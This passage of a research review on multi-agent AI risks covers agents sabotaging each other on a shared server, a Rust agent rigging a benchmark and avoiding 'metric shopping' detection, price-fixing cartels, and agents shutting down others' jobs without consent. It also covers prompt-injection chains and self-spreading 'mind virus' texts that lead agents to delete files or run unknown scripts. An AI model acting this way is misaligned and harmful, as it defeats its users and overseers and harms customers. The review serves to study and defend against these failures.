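One researcher set up a loop on purpose by telling two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents went on to design a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for. Shapira and colleagues first reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days. In a later version of the paper linked to the logs, they corrected this to about one hour, after which the agents stopped it themselves.

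The agents were less careful with programs they left running. When a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch for it going stale, Ash started two programs with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher then asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

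In another case, a false report spread from one agent to another. A researcher gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its email program instead. It lost access to its mailbox and announced that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the provider's server. The next day, its owner asked for a public summary, and Ash posted its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A day later, the researchers learned that an outside agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting confidential information without authorization. The email still existed, and the researcher who supplied the password had asked Ash to delete it.

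Ash also spread a false alarm. A researcher posing as its owner claimed that a man was planning to hurt people and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the warning on Moltbook, but its account there was temporarily suspended. Within minutes, recipients were asking about the email.

The most elaborate case began when a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to the document in Ash's memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special duties. One of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", required Ash to get other agents to shut down, so it sent Flux manipulative emails. Ash also shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence Jarvis too. According to the later version of the paper, Ash refused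 about half the time at first, but the researcher reworded the rules until it complied.

### Why each step can look reasonable

In the shop example, the agent that handles customer accounts has a log entry about an approved release. Correcting accounts after a fix is part of its job, and nothing in its context suggests that the approval was false. It would need the owner's original message to find the mistake, and that message is in the orchestrator's context. An agent can check whether an instruction fits its role and agrees with the text it has, but a plausible but false claim passes both checks.

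Repetition can make a false claim more convincing. For example, a false claim that an action was approved might appear in a delegated prompt, then in the log, then in the instructions to three more subagents. An agent that reads several of these may treat them as separate confirmations, although they all come from one sentence.

Shapira and colleagues describe a similar problem with the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, and Mira praised their agreement as "good redundancy". But they had checked the claim by messaging the supposedly stolen Discord account. If the claim had been true, the impostor would have fooled both agents in the same way.

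Total resource use is also hard to notice, because seeing it requires counting across all the agents. In the tree of 121 agents, no agent starts more than three others, and in the exchange between Ash and Flux, each agent only had to write the next reply.

Questioning everything would also be impractical for agents, since delegation saves time only if they accept most of what they receive. If 95% of handoffs are sound, an agent is usually right to trust the previous one, but a chain of 20 handoffs has a 64% chance of including at least one bad handoff, assuming errors are independent.

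Agents can sometimes catch a problem by comparing what they know. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but the request looked harmless to Mira, who complied. When both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug recognized the request and warned Mira that the researcher was trying the same thing on both of them. Mira decided to refuse such requests in future.

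## What happens when agents share files, servers or markets without a common plan?

Doug could warn Mira because both posted in the same channel, but many agents share important resources without a common channel. For example, the shop's owner might also hire a design studio, whose agent starts rebuilding the checkout page in the same files where the owner's agent is fixing the discount. Neither agent takes orders from the other or has been told that the other exists, so each finds only that its work keeps changing.

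Anthropic created situations like this in the experiments it published in August 2026, mostly with no agent in charge.

### Three agents and one server

In one experiment, Anthropic had three copies of a model each rewrite a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) in a different programming language. One agent had to use Rust, another TypeScript and the third Go. All three could change the server that held the backend, and at first none knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each of several Claude models.

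With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of the server, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their code as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware.

A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on how to resolve the conflict. Some runs never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They left apologies alongside the code, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

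The 98% figure measures only how the runs ended. In some runs, a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, but two hours is long enough to do lasting damage on a real server.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute peacefully with a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and in its reasoning it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost, accepted the result and handed over the backend. The choice of language wasn't the agents' to make, but the losing two gave up what their own users had asked for because of rules the agents had negotiated among themselves.

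Agents can also fight when their instructions don't conflict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In one case, a software bug started several Mythos 5 agents in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests while working on mathematics problems. Many of them shut down other agents and used disguises and decoys to avoid being shut down themselves. Agents that usually reach a truce in one setup may therefore still fight in another.

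### Why copies of one model choose alike

The migration agents clashed because they had different goals, but agents with the same goal can also get in each other's way by making the same choice. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at once to build a game, 18 of them created a branch named "mvp-game-loop" in the shared code. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half wrote either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

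In the most extreme case, the agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Asking more often makes sense for one agent, but it stops working when they all do it.

Copies of one model have the same training and often the same software around them. If they also start from the same prompt, their first choices can differ only by chance, and they rarely will when the model strongly favors one option. The agents can therefore make the same choice without communicating or imitating one another.

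*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains why agents that make the same decision can overload a limited resource. Suppose 100 agents share a server that can handle 45 requests at once, and each agent sends a request in 30% of rounds. If they decide independently, an average of 30 requests arrive per round, and the server overloads less than once in a thousand rounds. If they all decide alike, the average is still 30, but either none or all 100 requests arrive in each round, so the server overloads in 30% of rounds.

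If N agents each send a request with probability p, the variance of the total number of requests is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. For 100 agents, a correlation of just 0.1 makes the variance almost eleven times as large as it would be if the agents chose independently.

Random choice would solve the problem, but models are bad at producing it themselves. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. The goal was for a third of the group to take part. The prompt also included an irrelevant identifier, a long string of digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to use it as a random number, taking part if its numerical value fell in the lowest third of the possible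 range.

This worked well when each agent had its own identifier. When all four shared the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups. If they had chosen independently, this would have happened in about 20% of groups. On average, the groups would have come closer to the target if no agent had ever taken part. Even when the agents were explicitly told to choose at random and independently, all four still made the same choice in 61% and 69% of groups, respectively.

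Using models from different companies might not help much, because GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models mostly gave the same answer when given the same identifier, but Ezaki and colleagues didn't test mixed groups. Giving each agent its own random number did work, and the models followed it correctly in all 768 answers.

Taking turns can also break the symmetry. *DPBench* (2026) is based on a puzzle in which five diners share five forks and each needs two to eat. If everyone picks up one fork, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously, they got stuck in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for players who moved at random. When the agents acted one at a time, neither model ever got stuck. These models are old and there were few runs, but the results fit the explanation that agents collide because they reason similarly, and that random choices would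 often avoid this.

A more accurate model reduces this problem less than its lower error rate would suggest. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), Beaumaster and Schrater had three copies of a model infer a teammate's hidden characteristics, such as which tasks a rule made it prefer. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4 mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three copies misread the same teammate was 16% for GPT-5.4 mini and 9% for Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, those chances would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. These figures imply that when one copy of Opus 5.5 was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five.

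Whether shared errors do harm depends on the task. Suppose two agents are each wrong 20% of the time. If the second is a backup, the team fails only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If the team needs both to be right, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors but only 20% with fully shared ones. Copies of one model are therefore poor backups for each other, though they can be useful when a single mistake would spoil the whole task.

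### Agreement at the customers' expense

When agents in a market make the same choices, customers often suffer. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, with equal costs and instructions to maximize their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, although equal prices alone wouldn't prove it, since competition can also lead sellers with equal costs to the same price.

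Other tests suggest that models differ widely in this respect. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a June 2026 report on simulated businesses, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in 4 of 12. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which made peace most reliably on the shared server. Making peace and forming a cartel both require an agent to recognize what the others want and offer them a deal.

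Training also seems to matter. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic attributed lying and cartels in an earlier simulation to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. The behavior disappeared from that simulation when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs' results show that it could still occur in others. Anderson sees a general difficulty, because developers want agents that cooperate without colluding and resist exploitation without starting fights.

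### Whom to believe

Agents that share a task often depend on one another's reports. Anthropic tested whether an agent could detect a liar and whether a group could recognize the truth when only one member had it.

In the first experiment, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the lies eventually contradicted the honest reports. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models were generally better at working out which scout to ignore.

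The second experiment used a "hidden profile", a type of task designed to study human groups. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favored the worse option, while the facts that showed the other to be better were scattered among individual agents. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. The experiment used 400 groups per model.

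Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Guessing at random would have been right half the time, so the shared facts misled most groups. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The group had the information it needed, which often isn't the case after a poor handoff, but that information didn't determine the vote. Anthropic compares this with human groups, whose members may not mention what only they know, or may drop it once the others seem to agree.

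Telling agents to be more suspicious would help them resist the lying scout but make the hidden-profile task harder. In both tasks, one agent makes a claim that the others don't confirm. An agent that discounts such claims will reject the scout's lie, but it will also reject the private fact that should decide the vote.

An agent could do better at both tasks by distinguishing claims that others contradict from claims that are only unconfirmed. The lying scout disagrees with other scouts about the same route, while a colleague with a private fact contradicts nobody because the others don't have it. Mythos 5's strong results on both tasks suggest that a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

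Remembering who has been right before would also help, but many agents start each task with an empty context. Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions as well as judgment. For example, courts give less weight to testimony from interested parties, and the risk of a bad reputation discourages lying. Agents mostly lack such arrangements.

Agents can fail to combine what they know even when they need to. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a game about defusing bombs, a single GPT-5.6 Luna agent with all the information and tools succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 41% for three agents with the same resources divided among them.

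### When working together pays off

Shared work can also go well. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, the 45 agents with a forum found 266 vulnerabilities when they ran on Mythos Preview, while agents working independently found 21. The advantage is smaller per token, because the group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The group found about ten vulnerabilities per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three.

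The search areas differed too. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core directories, whereas the group could look anywhere. The group found about half of its vulnerabilities outside those directories. Within the core code, it had no clear advantage per token.

The two approaches had only 12 findings in common, so a developer could benefit from using both. The agents in the group also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, but the experiment can't show how much this helped compared with the freedom to search anywhere. The choice of model mattered a great deal, since a group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

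Searching for vulnerabilities suits a group because if one agent misses something, it doesn't spoil another's work. Programming a shared product is harder for a group. In *CooperBench*, an earlier test, coding agents succeeded 30% less often on average when they worked together than alone. Their messages were often vague or badly timed, and they didn't always do what they had promised.

Anthropic tested newer models by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the shared version. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged only a small fraction of them. Many changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

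Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files, so few changes conflicted. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents merged most of their changes while also working on one another's files.

Better merging didn't improve the games. They were all poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace that people couldn't follow. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

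### From the laboratory to real use

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. The agents in the migration experiment also had administrator rights on the shared server, which made it easier for them to lock one another out. On the other hand, Anthropic based that experiment on behavior it had seen in real use, and the fight between the mathematics agents happened by accident rather than in a planned test.

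Agents working for different people already share resources in ordinary products. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions a DoorDash tool that lets different people's agents add food to one group order, and Slack channels in which a team works alongside several agents. The study tested models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations of such situations. It compared a coordinator, which was one agent that served everybody, with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could send messages.

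The table shows how the two Claude models did in three of the four settings, as a share of the best possible result.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

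In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. One person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication, and the coordinator honored it about twice as often as the team did.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. These takeovers were usually associated with higher team scores, so a developer who measured only total output might reward them. Paliskara and colleagues used a model to judge consent and didn't check its judgments against people's.

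Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the coordinator.

A lead agent did not help with the group meals and trips, where the problem was timing. Other agents almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context before the order went through in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73% of the orders succeeded with Opus 5, up from 46% when they were rerun unchanged, and 62% succeeded with Sonnet 5, up from 30%.

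*Global Coherence* (2026) also suggests that knowing about a shared limit isn't enough to make agents respect it. Teams in the study had a joint limit of 20 tool calls but made between 57 and 72. Showing them the running total reduced the median to 29, though four of five teams still exceeded the limit. No team exceeded it when the software refused further calls.

It is hard to predict which models will coordinate well without help. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had a shared store of notes but were not told to coordinate through it. GPT-6 Astra agents used it to coordinate in all 50 runs and agents running on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40, but Sonnet 5 agents did so in only 2 of 50. The models differed mainly in whether their agents wrote any notes, since most agents would read what was there. Sonnet 5 had been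 the best model at sharing code in Anthropic's fantasy game, so a model that does well at one kind of shared work may not do well at another.

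## How can harmful text spread from agent to agent?

Reading shared notes helps agents coordinate, but it also exposes them to prompt injection, because an outsider may plant text in the notes that the agents mistake for an instruction. An attacker can also type such text directly into a chat. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when an agent instead finds the text in web pages, emails or files it opens while working.

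### From a web page to the customer list

Suppose the shop's orchestrator is checking whether the shop's payment provider has special rules for refunding gift cards. It starts a subagent that can only search the web. One page the subagent opens is a forum post by an attacker, who has hidden a false rule in white text on a white background: before refunding a gift card, a shop must send its customer list to a certain address for verification.

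A person would see a blank space on the page, but the subagent receives the page as plain text, without the colors. The subagent has neither the customer list nor any way to send it, so it does no harm itself. It reports that refunds take five days and that the provider requires shops to submit their customer list first.

The orchestrator sees only this summary, which mentions neither the forum nor the white letters. It writes a delegated prompt telling the agent that handles customer accounts to submit the list and then refund the customers. That agent can read the customer database and send email. It never saw the web page, and it received the order from the agent that normally directs its work.

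The false rule gained authority at each step. It began as a stranger's claim on the forum, became a finding in the summary, and then became an order in the delegated prompt. No agent disobeyed anyone. Claude Code warns that instructions inside a subagent's report carry no authority, but this might not help here because the rule appears in the report as a fact about the payment provider.

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer permissions can trick it into using its own on their behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a form on a website. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such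 separation, and the NCSC argues that training a model to recognize instructions, or marking which text is data, only adds the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated".

### How often planted text works

Current models resist most prompt-injection attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into a chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in content that an agent processes succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often.

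Even a 3.77% success rate is useful to an attacker who can try many times. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one version of a text will probably resist similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from failures and change the approach.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. At least some attacks succeeded against every model. In another public test, about 6,000 attempts on a single assistant all failed. Willison (2026) was impressed but still advised against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker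 might succeed.

These tests measure whether one agent obeys planted text. To spread, the text also has to reach other agents and work on them.

### When a text spreads and when it dies out

A self-propagating prompt is text that leads an agent to adopt it and pass it on. Whether it spreads depends on how many new agents each carrier of the text contacts, multiplied by the chance that a contacted agent adopts it and becomes a carrier too.

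Suppose each agent carrying a harmful text contacts five others, and each of those adopts the text with a probability of 10%. Each carrier then produces 0.5 new carriers on average. A hundred carriers lead to 50 more, those lead to 25, and the text dies out after reaching about 200 agents, including the original hundred. If the probability is 30%, each carrier produces 1.5 new ones on average. A hundred carriers then lead to 150 more, those lead to 225, and the tenth round adds almost 5,800.

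Harmful text tends to spread if the number of agents each carrier interacts with, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the text, is above 1. It tends to die out if the product is below 1. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same condition as a number of contacts. If the chance of adoption is p, each carrier must interact with more than 1/p agents for the text to spread, which means more than ten agents at 10% and at least four at 30%.

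A product above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak, because the first few carriers may happen to convert nobody. With five contacts and a 30% chance, a text that starts with one agent still dies out about 32% of the time. Growth also slows once most of the agents a carrier meets have already adopted the text. The condition also assumes that the chance of adoption stays the same across generations, which depends on whether agents pass the text on intact.

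### Two early demonstrations

In March 2024, researchers presented a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, made entirely of text. They called it Morris II after the internet worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and later retrieve the ones most relevant to a new draft. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, explain how it travels:

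1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions to copy the text into new messages and add private information from other emails.
2. The recipient's assistant stores the email without anyone having to click on a link.
3. When the recipient later asks for a draft on a related subject, the assistant retrieves the email and the model follows the instructions.
4. The recipient sends the draft, and the next person's assistant stores it.

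The first version of the worm worked on ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini Pro and LLaVA, according to the abstract that security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*. One variant hid the instructions in an image.

In a revised version of the study, Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose correspondence is public. The assistant ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. When it retrieved 20 emails for each draft, about one in five replies copied the worm and leaked private data. The assistant was much more likely to retrieve the worm if the attacker's email opened with a paragraph about Enron than with a general greeting.

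The worm could still spread after being copied many times. The researchers tested it in chains of 20 employees and made sure that the assistant retrieved it. Through the eleventh step, the worm copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time. By the twentieth, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the context.

The published version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. That is far above the threshold of 1 new infection per client needed for sustained spread. At the earlier rate of one in five, compromising 20 clients would take about 100 emails to new recipients.

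All of this happened in an email program the researchers built. A user who read the draft before sending it would probably notice the extra text. Developers have since replaced the models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the work as evidence that such a worm is feasible, and notes that nobody observed it on public email systems.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) applied the attack within a single multi-agent system. In its data theft scenario, which resembles the shop example, one agent reads a poisoned web page, email or PDF, another retrieves private records, and a third writes code that sends the records to the attacker. The planted text has a separate task for each role and a space where the stolen data accumulates as the text passes from agent to agent.

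Lee and Tiwari compared this text with a version that didn't tell agents to copy it. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the version without copying had trouble getting past the second agent, so it was useless for the data theft, which needed three agents. When all agents saw the whole conversation, copying mattered less. It even hindered data theft in larger groups, probably because the agents had to reproduce a long text on top of their other tasks.

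GPT-4o was better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at ignoring the planted text. But attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more often overall, because once it accepted the text, it copied the instructions and carried them out more accurately. A more capable model can therefore be more likely to spread and act on harmful text, unless its resistance improves at least as much as its competence.

In another experiment, GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs in simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents. Harmful text that started with one agent reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after about five rounds and all 50 in the largest after about eleven. But it spread only if it included a line that made the agents' memory system rate it as important. Without that line, GPT-4o rated the text's importance at 1.9 out of 10 on average. The agents then stopped recalling it, and it died out within a few rounds.

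Lee and Tiwari proposed tagging as a defense, in which the software puts the sending agent's name before each message so that the receiving agent can tell it from a user's request. An agent may still follow instructions tagged as coming from another agent, and tagging alone reduced the success of attacks by only 5%.

Tagging worked much better together with other defenses. One of these, marking, inserts a special symbol throughout text from other agents. Marking alone blocked every attack until Lee and Tiwari adapted the attack to it, after which 76% succeeded. Marking and tagging together blocked all of them. With tagging and an order never to let other text change the user's instructions, 3% of attacks succeeded. However, Lee and Tiwari wrote the attacks by hand and warn that attacks generated by an algorithm may get around such defenses.

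### Texts that win agents over

In both demonstrations, the planted text took control of an agent much as a jailbreak does. In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues published a study of whether a text could also spread by persuasion, with each agent choosing to adopt an idea and recommend it to others. They call such an idea a "mind virus".

The researchers used a simple form of artificial evolution to find texts that spread. A model, Kimi K2.5, wrote variations on a set of candidate texts. The researchers tried each candidate on real agents, scored how well it spread, and had Kimi vary the best ones again, usually for 9 to 14 generations. In one experiment, Kimi could also read the conversations to see where a text had failed. They chose Kimi because Claude models refused to write such texts.

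One test put six agents on a shared programming project. Five were ordinary coding agents. The sixth had the evolved text in its system prompt and could only send messages to the others. After 30 turns, the researchers warned each coding agent that its context was about to be erased and gave it a last chance to write in its memory file. They counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the idea.

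The ideas ranged from love of whales and the welfare of AI systems to one country's dominance and AI's dominance over humans. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents that were supposed to write ordinary code began to design software for translating whale calls, and some of them recruited others. In a run with Gemini 3 Flash, agents adopted the idea of AI supremacy, stopped their assigned work and wrote scripts to keep their new mission going. Infected agents also discussed "purging" agents that hadn't joined.

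Seriously harmful actions were rare. Agents went as far as trying to change their host server's settings in only one of 20 trials.

A text was harder to spread if it was harmful. The harmless ideas spread in nearly all the models, but the idea of AI supremacy spread only in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all rejected it.

**The shape of the network** also affected how far the idea spread. When the infected agent could message only one colleague, who could then message the rest, few agents adopted the idea. The texts had evolved in a team where the infected agent could message everyone, and they usually failed to spread past the first colleague. This is somewhat reassuring in the shop's case, because an attacker there can reach only the agent that reads the web.

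### A chain of agents that forget

A text must make the second jump to spread widely, so Papadopoulos and colleagues built another test around it. Two agents meet, exchange messages for up to ten turns each, and then lose their contexts but keep their files. If the new agent's files contain the idea and a reason to pass it on, that agent then meets others.

Each agent has a personality file modelled on the one in OpenClaw, the program that ran the agents with real email accounts in *Agents of Chaos*. The agent can edit this file, and the software copies it into the system prompt whenever the agent starts.

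Some ideas changed as they passed between agents. A text about American dominance started as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology, but several agents later it had become a note about the importance of Linux and a common type of processor. A text about AI supremacy turned into an offer to write some monitoring scripts. These texts spread as well as before but no longer carried the original message. Sometimes the texts evolved to include an order to copy them word for word, which solved the problem.

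The researchers also evolved texts to make agents take specific actions. One led agents to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, another to secretly change how their code was labelled, a third to delete a user's personal files, and a fourth to run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread in both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, usually by presenting the action as useful. The deletion text, for example, described the files as rubbish left by a previous user. A fifth text, meant to steal secrets, never spread among the Haiku agents.

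Agents that wrote the text in their personality file, as 88% of infected agents did, went on to infect 55% of the agents they met. Those that saved it in another file infected only 17%, mostly because they didn't mention it in their next conversation. By the spread condition, the number of infected agents grows if each carrier of the first kind meets at least two others, while carriers of the second kind must each meet at least six. Developers could therefore slow such texts considerably by not letting agents edit their own system prompts.

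Resistance varied between models, and general ability didn't predict it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put a text directly into its personality file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, although less so when its personality file was empty. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action texts as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

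Agents with no task and no defined personality were the easiest to infect. Giving them programming work reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents focused on the work and didn't pass the text on. Agents also showed more suspicion when the prompt described the meeting as part of a social network.

Many of the evolved texts shared an odd style, with talk of resonance, consciousness, "nodes" and memories that must survive. These themes were about as common in texts that Kimi wrote without any selection, so they seem to come mostly from what models associate with spreading rather than from selection. Removing them still made most texts somewhat less effective, especially the harmful ones.

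### A short warning

The strongest protection by far was a paragraph added to the end of the personality file. It warned the agent that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and told it to refuse any request both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. With this warning in place, the action texts stopped spreading entirely. Some of the warned agents persuaded the carriers to remove the text from their files.

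Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve texts that could get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond a single agent. A few agents agreed to perform the action but refused to pass the text on, which ended the chain.

The warning probably works so well because it describes an open request to spread, which these texts have to include. It might therefore fail against a text that spreads without such a request. The researchers ran the 15 generations only against Claude Haiku 4.5, and they acknowledge that a text combined with a strong jailbreak might get an agent to ignore its system prompt. Warnings can also do harm if they make agents distrust legitimate instructions.

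Warning some of the agents would be enough to stop the spread. If each carrier meets five others at random and infects 55% of them, it produces 2.75 new carriers on average. Once about 64% of the agents were immune, each carrier would produce fewer than one new carrier on average, and the text would die out.

### The search on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for mind viruses outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. They began with 1.4 million posts published up to March 18, 2026, and removed a large spam campaign, which left 700,000. They then searched for phrases such as requests to repost or to change one's personality file, which narrowed the set to about 35,000 posts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something.

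The researchers then looked for other posts that shared links, unusual names or wording with these attempts. In several groups of posts that at first looked like successful outbreaks, one account or a handful of accounts had written most of the posts. In the clearest example, the instructions were to post in a particular forum, add the same invitation to all future posts and save the rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the instructions, but the text did not spread beyond them, and their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts did.

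A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to an exception. Posts about it continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. Its installation command overwrote an agent's personality file, but fewer than ten posts by other agents passed the command on. People also found the religion funny and shared it, so some of the apparent spread between agents may have gone through their owners.

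The search covered only public posts, and it could have missed subtle texts because it began with phrases that openly ask for action. But an experiment supports its result. The researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, where their evolutionary method failed to produce any text that spread through posts alone. Agents distrusted the posts, and other content diluted the message. The researchers had moderate success only with Gemini 3 Flash and a script that rewrote the agent's personality file directly, a method that no longer depends on persuasion.

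Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. An effective text takes a lot of work to produce and may fail on another model, and a short warning can stop it. Attackers also often have easier options. If all the agents in a team run on one machine, taking over any one of them may be enough. On a social network, a spammer can post the same message many times.

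They expect the risk to grow if companies use more specialized agents with different permissions. An attacker might then have to go through several agents to reach the one with access to customer data, as in the shop. A widespread infection would also be hard to remove, because any carrier left behind could infect the rest again.

The texts in these experiments were all created deliberately, but agents also adopt ideas from other agents when no outsider has planted anything. Anderson notes, for example, that in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's agents used attack methods that other agents had posted on a message board.

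### A bias hidden in a number

A person reading the messages in those experiments could see the request in each text. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether a preference could spread from agent to agent without being mentioned.

The method relies on the fact that telling a language model to love a particular number can also change its preferences about unrelated things. For example, telling the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to love 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favorite animal. Weckbecker and colleagues found such links by trying every three-digit number from 000 to 999.

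They then arranged six agents in a line. In the system prompt, they instructed the first agent to love the chosen number, and a user asked it to share that love. The first agent talked to the second, which talked to the third, and so on. Afterwards, the researchers asked each agent for its favorite animal. They excluded conversations in which anyone had mentioned the animal in question (under 1%).

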